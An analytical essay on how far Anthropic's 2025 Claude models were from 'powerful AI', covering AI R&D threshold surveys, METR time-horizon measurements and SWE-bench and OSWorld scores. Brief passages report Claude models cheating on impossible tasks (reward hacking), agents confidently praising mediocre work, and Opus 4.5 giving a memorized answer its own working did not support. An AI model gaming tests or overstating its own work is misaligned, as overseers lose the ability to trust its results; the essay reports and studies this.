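METR reviewed that second survey from outside Anthropic and had access to its questions. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide on the threshold. The lowest probability staff could choose was below 50%, so an employee who thought replacement 40% likely would have given the same answer as one who thought it impossible. METR's own trials had also made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI helps them. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but only because of outside evidence. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate on its own.

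Some of this may not apply to Opus 4.5, because Anthropic did not publish the wording of the November survey. But the trials were still far too short to test weeks of work, and the participants work for the company affected by the result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, about a similar survey for a later model, suggests having a third party question employees, managers and leaders instead.

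A test result is also easier to check than an opinion. Anyone can see that 0.514 is below 0.6, and a company that sets the threshold in advance cannot easily move it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the change a "concerning shift from benchmarks to vibes", though he still thought Opus 4.5 was safe enough. Mowshowitz accepted that heavy users are well placed to judge, but he wanted Anthropic to say in advance that their judgment would be decisive, and to build harder tests.

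Opus 4.5 also came close to Anthropic's limits in biology. Anthropic had said that it would take notice if the model more than doubled experts' scores at planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, or if their plans averaged fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18. The scores rose by a factor of 1.97, and the plans averaged 5.6 errors. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the second limit to 1.8 errors, which it said better represented the obstacles in a real laboratory. That may be true, but the change also made the limit harder to reach just as the models were approaching it.

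### Anthropic's answer to the problem

Anthropic wrote in the card that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult". It expected that models would soon solve all well-defined short tasks that experts can do, but would still be unable to automate much longer ones. It thought more tests might help, but that it would have to rely more on expert judgment, as it already did for biological weapons.

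Anthropic responded mainly by reducing how much depended on whether Opus 4.5 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The model already had the ASL-3 security required at that threshold, so the only remaining requirement was a written argument about the risk from a model's own goals. Anthropic had published a report making that argument for Opus 4 and believed it could make at least as strong a case for Opus 4.5, which misbehaved less in its tests. It did not write a report for Opus 4.5, but promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold.

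This is a sensible way to handle the safety rule, because a company that takes the precautions anyway no longer needs to argue about whether its model has crossed an unclear threshold. Mowshowitz would have preferred the report for Opus 4.5 itself, and disliked the habit of being satisfied that one could be written. But we can't infer from a promise to take precautions how far away powerful AI is.

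The available evidence still favours Anthropic's conclusion. Opus 4.5 failed the one week-long task and solved fewer than half of the hard bugs, and none of its heaviest users thought it could replace a junior colleague. So thirteen months before the end of 2026, the company's best released model could not match an entry-level researcher and was further still from matching a Nobel laureate. In February, clear failures on research engineering had supported the same conclusion about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By November most of those failures were gone, and Anthropic had no test that could measure how far its models still had to go.

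AI R&D-4 may also be the wrong threshold to watch. A model reaches it only by being able to replace a researcher completely, but as METR points out, AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. A company whose models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results would have most of the feedback loop that Amodei described, even if none of those models could do a junior researcher's whole job. The relevant figure would then be the productivity gain, which Anthropic had measured only by asking its staff.

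## How long Claude could work alone: company reports and METR's measurements

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, completes tasks of hours, days or weeks without help. Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4 with a seven-hour coding session and, four months later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one of more than 30 hours. METR measured a much smaller improvement. It estimated that Opus 4 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person 86 minutes, and Sonnet 4.5 one that takes 122 minutes. METR's figures are the better guide to the year's progress, but they are imprecise, and the pace they suggest depends heavily on one model, Opus 4.5.

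### Seven hours at Rakuten

The seven-hour report came from Rakuten, which tried Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic described the job as an open-source refactor (reorganizing code without changing what it does) "running independently for 7 hours". Yusuke Kaji, Rakuten's general manager of AI, said in a statement printed by SiliconANGLE (2025) that the model "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours" on a complex open-source project. Goldman and Nolan (2025) noted in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* that Anthropic had supplied the example.

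Anthropic's customer story *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code* has the most detail. It probably describes the same session, since the company, duration and kind of project all match, though it names only the tool, Claude Code, and not the model. Kenta Naruse, a machine-learning engineer, asked Claude Code to add a feature to vLLM, a large open-source library for running language models. The feature extracts activation vectors, the lists of numbers that represent a model's internal state as it processes text. Claude Code finished in a single run. Naruse wrote no code during the run but "provided occasional guidance", and the results matched a reference method's with 99.9% numerical accuracy.

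So Claude was adding a new feature to the library, which is more than a refactor, and it had some help, though how much the help mattered is unknown. One hint can save hours, as it did when Hume told Opus 4.5 what score was possible on the hiring exam. The accuracy figure is good evidence that the feature calculates the right numbers, but the code could still be slow, hard to maintain or unacceptable to vLLM's developers. The job was also unusually easy to check because a reference method already existed, which isn't true of most engineering work.

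Rakuten also left out two more important facts: how many other long jobs it had tried, and how long Naruse would have needed to write the feature by hand. A customer is likely to talk about the job that went well. Without an estimate of Naruse's time, Claude's seven hours might have replaced anything from an afternoon to two weeks of work.

### Thirty hours and 11,000 lines

Anthropic made the 30-hour claim in a single sentence of its launch post for Sonnet 4.5. In that sentence, it referred to "complex, multi-step tasks" but did not name any of the tasks or describe a result.

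Press reports added a few details about the 30-hour run. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which summarizes an article in The Verge, describes a workplace chat application of about 11,000 lines. The model stopped when the task was complete. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, relayed the company's statement that the run needed "minimal oversight", which implies there was some.

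Anthropic may have had more than one such run. According to KnowTechie, Anthropic researcher David Hershey told TechCrunch about a 30-hour run in which the model built an app, set up databases, bought domain names and performed a SOC 2 audit. SOC 2 is a standard for protecting customers' data, and a formal report on it has to come from an outside accounting firm, so the model can only have done an internal check. A customer quoted in the launch post mentioned "30+ hours of autonomous coding". If these were separate projects, they support the claim better than a single lucky run would, but Anthropic did not say how many runs it started or how many failed.

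Writing 11,000 lines in 30 hours works out to about six lines a minute. At ten tokens a line, a model producing 50 tokens a second could write the whole program in under 40 minutes. Most of the 30 hours must therefore have gone on reading, reasoning, testing, rewriting and waiting for other software. Human programmers also spend most of their time this way, but we can't tell from the duration whether the model was working carefully or repeating itself without making progress.

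An engineer at Anthropic later described similar experiments, which give some idea of what these long runs were like. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it believed its context was nearly full, and summarizing the earlier part of the session didn't fix this. The engineer's team therefore had one agent split the project into a list of tasks and another build one feature at a time. Between sessions, the scaffold cleared the context and started a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. Anthropic hasn't said whether the 30-hour run worked like this. If it did, the run was a series of shorter sessions, and the project held together in large part because of the scaffold.

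Applications from these early experiments often looked impressive but had bugs. Opus 4.5 mostly no longer finished early, so the engineer could run it in one continuous session, but quality was still a problem. Working alone, it built a tool for making retro video games in which the editors looked right but the game didn't respond to the player's controls. A more elaborate scaffold, with separate agents to plan the project and test the result, produced a working game but cost more than 20 times as much.

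The engineer also found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, so a model's decision to stop is weak evidence that it has finished. Nobody outside Anthropic published a test of the chat application, so we don't know whether a company could have used it.

### Running time and difficulty

Even an accurate record of how long these runs lasted would not measure how hard the work was. A faster chip shortens a run without making the model less capable, and a scaffold that repeatedly prompts the model for improvements lengthens it. In the Anthropic engineer's web design experiments, some runs lasted four hours largely because a second agent had to click through each version of the page before the next round could start.

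METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. It also distinguishes long tasks from collections of short ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand agents could each solve one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

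Company-reported running times and METR's estimates give very different rates of progress. If running time measured capability, the rise from seven hours to 30 between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 would mean a doubling every 62 days. METR's estimates for the same two models imply a doubling about every 258 days. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* also reports Anthropic's more modest claim that its new models can handle tasks twice as complex every six months. That rate is much closer to METR's results up to that point than the 62-day doubling is.

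In everyday use, Claude worked alone for far shorter periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it bigger jobs. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December.

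These figures show how unusual the seven-hour and 30-hour runs were. They don't measure how long Claude could have kept going, because they come from interactive sessions in which people step in.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

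To measure it, METR first needs tasks with known human times. Its original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can grade the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary average. For tasks with no reliable human time, METR uses an estimate.

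Next, the model attempts every task, usually six to eight times, in a scaffold that METR has adjusted on a separate set of practice tasks. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR uses software and human reviewers to check for reward hacking, and corrects the scores where they find it. This check matters for Claude because the models often cheated on Anthropic's impossible tasks.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates human time to the chance of success:

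P(success) = σ(β · log₂(*h* / *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the predicted success rate is σ(0), or one half. The slope, β, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to the model's passes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that 20 variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

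METR estimates the margin of error by recalculating the time horizon on many random resamples of its data. It resamples the groups of tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the attempts at each task. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

### The curve for Opus 4.5

METR's first estimates for Opus 4.5 were a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The function σ reaches 0.8 when its input is ln 4, or about 1.386, and log₂(289 / 27) is about 3.42. Dividing the first by the second gives a β of about 0.41. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which makes β about 0.58 for the same curve.) The predictions are then:

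| Time a human expert needs | Opus 4.5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Opus 4.5's odds of success fall by only about a third each time a task doubles in length. It would succeed roughly half the time on the two-to-eight-hour tasks of Anthropic's lowest autonomy checkpoint. This fits the company's earlier description of its models as "arguably" at that level.

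A 50% chance of success averages over tasks a model always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it completes only some of the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks that had mixed results.

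A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every job shorter than five hours, because the horizon is based on a 50% success rate. A METR researcher who helped create the measure notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That number is meaningless in itself, because METR would need about 300 varied and nearly flawless tasks of each length to measure such high reliability, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a model can work dependably.

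### What METR found in 2025

METR published its estimates during 2025, then revised some of them in January 2026 using a larger set of tasks. All figures are 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38–132) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
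| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 (56–215) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Each estimate is higher than the one before, but most consecutive estimates are too close to rank the models with confidence. The METR researcher thinks it matters little whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. However, errors partly cancel when models are compared, because the models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones.

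The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports Anthropic's launch claim that Claude Code could finish tasks of 45 minutes or more in one pass, if "could" means succeeding about half the time. In its timeline, Anthropic had also promised "hours of independent work" in 2025. By November, Opus 4.5 had met that milestone on the kind of task METR uses, with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, it could still only handle tasks of less than half an hour.

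For the January revision, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The Claude estimates rose by 7% to 18%, well within the original margins of error. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for leading models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would explain part of the apparent acceleration.

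In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. METR reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's revised horizon from 320 minutes to 256.

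### One release sets the pace

The doubling time of a horizon is the number of days between two releases divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. Sonnet 4.5 came out 217 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon 2.18 times as long. That is 1.12 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 193 days, almost the same as METR's long-run average of 196 days for the leading models of 2019 to 2025. An observer in October would have concluded that Claude was improving at the usual rate.

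Eight weeks later, Opus 4.5 raised the year's pace from ordinary to fast. Measured from the same starting point, the doubling time fell to about 115 days. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 alone, it was 45 days.

Some of that jump probably came from an unluckily low score for Sonnet 4.5. While revising its suite, METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a widely used alternative from the UK's AI Security Institute. To see whether the move mattered, it reran several models on the original tasks. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and Opus 4.5 slipped from 289 to 270. METR found no statistically significant difference in either model's scores between the two systems, so these changes are probably mostly chance. The effect on the doubling times is large all the same:

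| Doubling time, in days | Original results | Same tasks, new software | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 | 193 | 147 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 45 | 78 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 115 | 124 | 113 |

The figure for the whole period is the most stable, because it covers the most time and the largest change. On the revised tasks, Claude's horizon doubled every 116 days up to Opus 4 and every 112 days from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. So progress in 2025 may have been steadier than it appeared in the original results, with Sonnet 4.5 as a low reading between the two Opus models.

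The estimate still depends on Opus 4.5, whose horizon is the least certain in the series. The METR researcher had "no idea" whether its true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is held at 56 minutes, the lower value gives a doubling time of 143 days and the higher one 98. The March correction also implies slower growth. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nothing, the revised doubling time would lengthen from 113 days to 130. A doubling time of about four months is a reasonable summary of the year, but three or five months would also fit the evidence.

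### Too few long tasks, and too few people to time them

Opus 4.5's interval is wide, from under two hours to more than 21, because the model succeeded on many of the longest tasks in the test, leaving few that were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. Based on its experience with the model, METR would have been surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours. The additional long tasks in the revised suite lowered the upper limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval is still very wide.

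Another weakness of the long tasks is that people had completed only five of the 31 longest under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the rest would take. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. In noisy data, the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so many of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than METR estimated. That would inflate the horizons of the best models. When METR treated every task over eight hours as taking exactly eight, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

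METR replies that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend. Its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, and the horizons of models since 2019 range from seconds to hours, so even a twofold error barely changes the doubling time. This is a good answer for a six-year trend, but it is less reassuring for the nine months in which Claude's horizon grew fivefold. METR's Tom Cunningham has made the same point internally, saying that if the long tasks are systematically mistimed, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. METR's attempt to correct for the noise made little difference to any model before Opus 4.5, but the year's faster pace depends on Opus 4.5 itself.

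METR leaves out attempts that people gave up on, and counting them would raise its estimates of how long some tasks take humans. But the professionals it timed had no background knowledge of each task, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. A five-hour horizon is therefore closer to five hours of a newcomer's work than to five hours of an Anthropic engineer's work on a familiar project.

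### The 80% horizon that barely moved

Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter, at 27 minutes compared with 32. Opus 4.5 may have become better at occasionally finishing a long job without becoming any more reliable. That would be a serious limitation for anyone hoping to leave AI unsupervised.

It could also be an artefact of the fit. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its shape can't change at the top without also changing at the bottom. If a model fails a few tasks that take a person under a minute, a steep curve would give those failures almost no probability, so the best fit is flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. More success on very long tasks also flattens the curve. A model can therefore improve at hard tasks, get no worse at easy ones, and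 end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

Small changes in slope can change the 80% horizon a lot. If β for Opus 4.5 were 0.55 instead of 0.41, its 80% horizon would be about 50 minutes, and its 50% horizon would stay the same. METR calculated the 27-minute figure with its mistaken penalty still in place, and that penalty generally lowered 80% horizons. Errors in the human times also lower them.

METR also fitted other curves to its data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by as much as 35% and raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting gave every model the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so one cannot stay flat while the other doubles. This suggests that most of the differences in slope between models are noise, and that the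 flat 80% horizon is poor evidence of stalled reliability. It doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 was more reliable than its predecessors, because the shared slope partly assumes that conclusion. The same analysis also suggests that the 50% horizon is somewhat too high.

### Clean tasks, messy jobs and computer screens

All these estimates are for tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. Code can pass every test and still need hours of repair before a team would accept it. METR doesn't dispute that this limits how well its estimates apply to real jobs.

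It is also hard to fix, because AI companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade, and models do practise on this kind of task. To avoid overestimating the models, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies build for training.

The time a task takes a human may not be the right scale for every kind of work. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect how long it takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success, and the METR researcher still doesn't know why.

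Time horizons differ between fields by more than any of these corrections. When METR applied its method outside software, horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its five-hour horizon in programming would correspond to between three and seven minutes of visual computer use. This estimate is probably too low, because the ratio comes from earlier models and Claude's computer use improved quickly in the second half of 2025. METR reports that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, from different starting points, which supports the idea of broad progress. But powerful AI has to be better than the most capable people at visual computer use as well as programming, and a field that starts 40 times behind needs more than five extra doublings to catch up.

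METR's method cannot measure very long projects. None of its tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours, and none involves going back and forth with another person. Most human projects that last for months depend on colleagues, and a system that meets Amodei's definition would ask for clarification when a smart employee would. The METR researcher cannot say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives, because no task in the suite tests the difference.

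## What the rise in SWE-bench and OSWorld scores means

Between February and November 2025, Claude's best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 80.9%, and its best score on OSWorld rose from about 36% to 66.3%. The share of tasks the models failed fell by about half on both benchmarks. Most of this change probably reflects better models, but some of the tests are faulty and some of the answers have leaked into training data, so exactly how much the models improved is uncertain.

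### Seven releases side by side

| Release | Date (2025) | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 62.3% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 72.7% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 72.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 74.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 77.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October | 73.3% | – |
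| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 80.9% | 66.3% |

XLANG Lab measured the 35.6% on the repaired version of OSWorld. The other scores come from Anthropic.

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these steps. A ten-point gain from 50% removes a fifth of a model's failures, while a ten-point gain from 90% removes all of them. One alternative is to calculate the share of remaining failures that each release removed. Another is to use log-odds:

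log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of tasks solved. Solving 50% of tasks gives odds of 1 to 1, 75% gives 3 to 1, and 90% gives 9 to 1. Each tripling of the odds adds 1.1 to the log-odds, so going from 50% to 75% counts as much as going from 75% to 90%. Dividing the change in log-odds by the number of months between releases gives the monthly rate of improvement.

From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the failure rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 22.8% to 19.1%, a 16% reduction. The odds of success rose from 3.39 to 4.24, which adds 0.22 to the log-odds. The models were released 1.8 months apart, so the log-odds rose by about 0.12 a month. The table below gives the same figures for each step between record scores. It leaves out Opus 4 and Haiku 4.5, which set no records.

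| Step | SWE-bench: points | Failures removed | Log-odds per month | OSWorld: points | Failures removed | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 | 10.4 | 28% | 0.17 | 6.6 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.1 | 1.8 | 7% | 0.04 | 2.2 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7 | 11% | 0.08 | 17.0 | 31% | 0.38 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 16% | 0.12 | 4.9 | 13% | 0.12 |
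| February to November | 18.6 | 49% | 0.10 | 30.7 | 48% | 0.14 |

Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed after May, most sharply when measured in percentage points. Claude's failure rate fell by 28% in the three months to May and by 30% in the six months after. Measured in log-odds, progress after May was less than half as fast as before. On OSWorld, more than half of the year's gain came in a single step, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5.

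Log-odds also allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. On METR's curve, each doubling of task length lowers Opus 4.5's log-odds of success by about 0.41. Claude's horizon grew by 2.4 doublings between February and November. If SWE-bench problems behaved like METR's tasks and every model had the same slope, the log-odds on SWE-bench should have risen by just under 1. They rose by 0.94. The two methods therefore give similar totals for the year, although the assumptions are too loose to expect such a close match, and the timing differs because METR found most of the growth after May.

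### Changes in how the tests were run

The first and last SWE-bench Verified scores are easier to compare than the ones between them, because neither model used extended thinking. Sonnet 4.5 had a thinking budget and extra instructions, which probably make its gain over the previous model look too large and Opus 4.5's gain over Sonnet 4.5 look too small.

Leaving out the 11 problems that Anthropic's computers couldn't run in February makes little difference to the result. It raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 63.7%, so the failure rate falls by 47% over the year instead of 49%. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for similar reasons, and calculates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

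Scaffolds affect scores more. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and test environments, raised its token limits and reran key models. The same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI also deletes each project's history after the bug report so that models can't look up the developers' fix. Companies make many such choices differently, but Anthropic's own series of scores is more consistent because Anthropic used a simple scaffold all year.

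The main problem with comparing OSWorld scores is that Anthropic has given conflicting accounts of which version of the benchmark it used. In the footnotes to the Sonnet 4.5 launch post, Anthropic wrote that all the OSWorld scores in the post, including Sonnet 4's 42.2%, came from the repaired version. But in a chart note in the February 2026 launch post for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it wrote that scores before Sonnet 4.5 came from the original version. If the later note is correct, the 19-point gain from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is a difference between scores on two different tests.

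This hardly matters for Sonnet 4, which scored about the same in XLANG Lab's own run on the repaired version. Opus 4.1's 44.4% is less certain. The repairs raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by almost 8 points. If Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 on the original version, and the repairs would have raised its score by as much, the jump to Sonnet 4.5 was about 9 points rather than 17.

This doubt doesn't affect the total gain for the year, because the February and November scores both come from the repaired version. Other comparisons mix scores from the original and repaired versions. Briefly's *Anthropic's latest Sonnet is better at using computers* reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5%, up from 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured from 3.7 Sonnet's 35.6% on the repaired version, the gain is about 37 points instead of 44.5.

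Even the repaired version keeps changing. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had changed another 10% of the task instructions since July 2025, and that about 10% of tasks depend on live websites, which can change at any time.

### Tests that reject working fixes

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data.

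To check the tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of the problems (about 82) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the bug report. In a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the model gets a description of only one bug, but the tests cover three that the developers had fixed together.

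These faults are more common than earlier reviews suggested. Epoch AI once judged the benchmark's error rate "relatively low" and estimated it at 5% to 10%, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The 82 faulty problems OpenAI found are 16% of the full set, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 59.4% fault rate among the audited problems doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, where faults are likely to be more common.

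Faulty tests lower every model's score, but they can also hide progress. If some problems are unsolvable, the highest possible score is below 100%, and Claude removed a larger share of the failures it could have avoided:

| Share of problems that no model can fairly solve | Avoidable failures removed, February to November |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 16.4% (OpenAI's 82 problems) | 87% |

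Under the last assumption, the highest fair score is 83.6%, and Opus 4.5 scored less than three points below that. That would explain why points became so hard to gain after May.

But later models went well past that limit. R&D World (2026) collected scores from the companies' system cards in June 2026 and listed 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. That leaves only about 22 unsolved problems, so Mythos 5 must have solved at least around 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had faulted. Perhaps many of these were more solvable than the engineers thought, because a strong model can guess what a project's developers would have done. Or the model may have had information that was not in the bug report.

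### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. One came from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, and included it in its solution.

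OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal it. A separate judge model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. When asked about a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, Opus 4.5 named the right file and function. It also reproduced, word for word, the lines of code that the developers had removed and the comment above them. All three models could recall similar details for some problems.

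OpenAI's examples show that Opus 4.5 saw at least some of the answers in training. They don't show how much its score benefited, because a model that recalls a fix after persistent questioning may not recall it while working on a bug. OpenAI didn't publish a count of how many problems each model remembered. It competes with Anthropic, though it found the same fault in its own model.

Anthropic tries to keep test material out of its training data. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic describes three filters:

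- **Exact matches.** It removes documents that contain five or more question-and-answer pairs from a test.
- **Near matches.** It breaks each document into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and removes the document if more than 40% of them also appear in a test.
- **Canary strings.** Some test authors add a distinctive string of characters to their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Anthropic removes documents containing these strings.

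Some material gets through anyway, as a problem from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition shows. The problem concerns randomly chosen sets of divisors of 2025, and its answer is the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. That fraction gives 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct answer.

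The answer of 237 is correct, because without the mistaken subtraction the fraction simplifies to 109/128, and 109 plus 128 is 237. Opus 4.5 never did that calculation, so it had probably memorized the answer. Anthropic investigated and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models still in the training data. It warned that this contamination may have inflated the model's AIME score of about 93%.

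Bug fixes should be even harder to filter out of training data than mathematics answers. Once Django's maintainers accept a fix, it becomes part of the source code, so any current copy of Django includes it. A filter that looks for documents resembling a benchmark test won't remove Django, and an AI company that wants its model to write good Python would have little reason to want it removed.

Contamination exaggerates progress only if it grew from one model to the next. The fixes were public before Anthropic trained any of its 2025 models, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have memorized some as well. If each model had benefited equally, all the scores would be too high but the gain would be about right. Suppose instead that Opus 4.5 solved 31 problems from memory, the same number as GPT-5.2's suspicious solutions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none that way. The year's gain would then be 12.4 points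 instead of 18.6, and failures would have fallen by 33% instead of 49%. Even in this pessimistic case, a good part of the improvement would be real.

### How much of OSWorld is about using a screen

OSWorld has had less trouble with leaked answers, but it tests computer use less directly than it appears to. Epoch AI reviewed the 361 tasks that most testers use and found that they are typically short, with a median of six actions, such as clicks or keystrokes. One task is to fill the background of an open image with green. Only 12% take more than 20 actions. The college students who set the human baseline needed a median of two minutes per task.

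Many tasks also require little use of the screen. A model can do about 15% of OSWorld tasks entirely with typed commands, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. In one task, the model must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can write a few lines of Python that edit the file. Epoch AI saw Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets, although its scaffold included no tool for running code.

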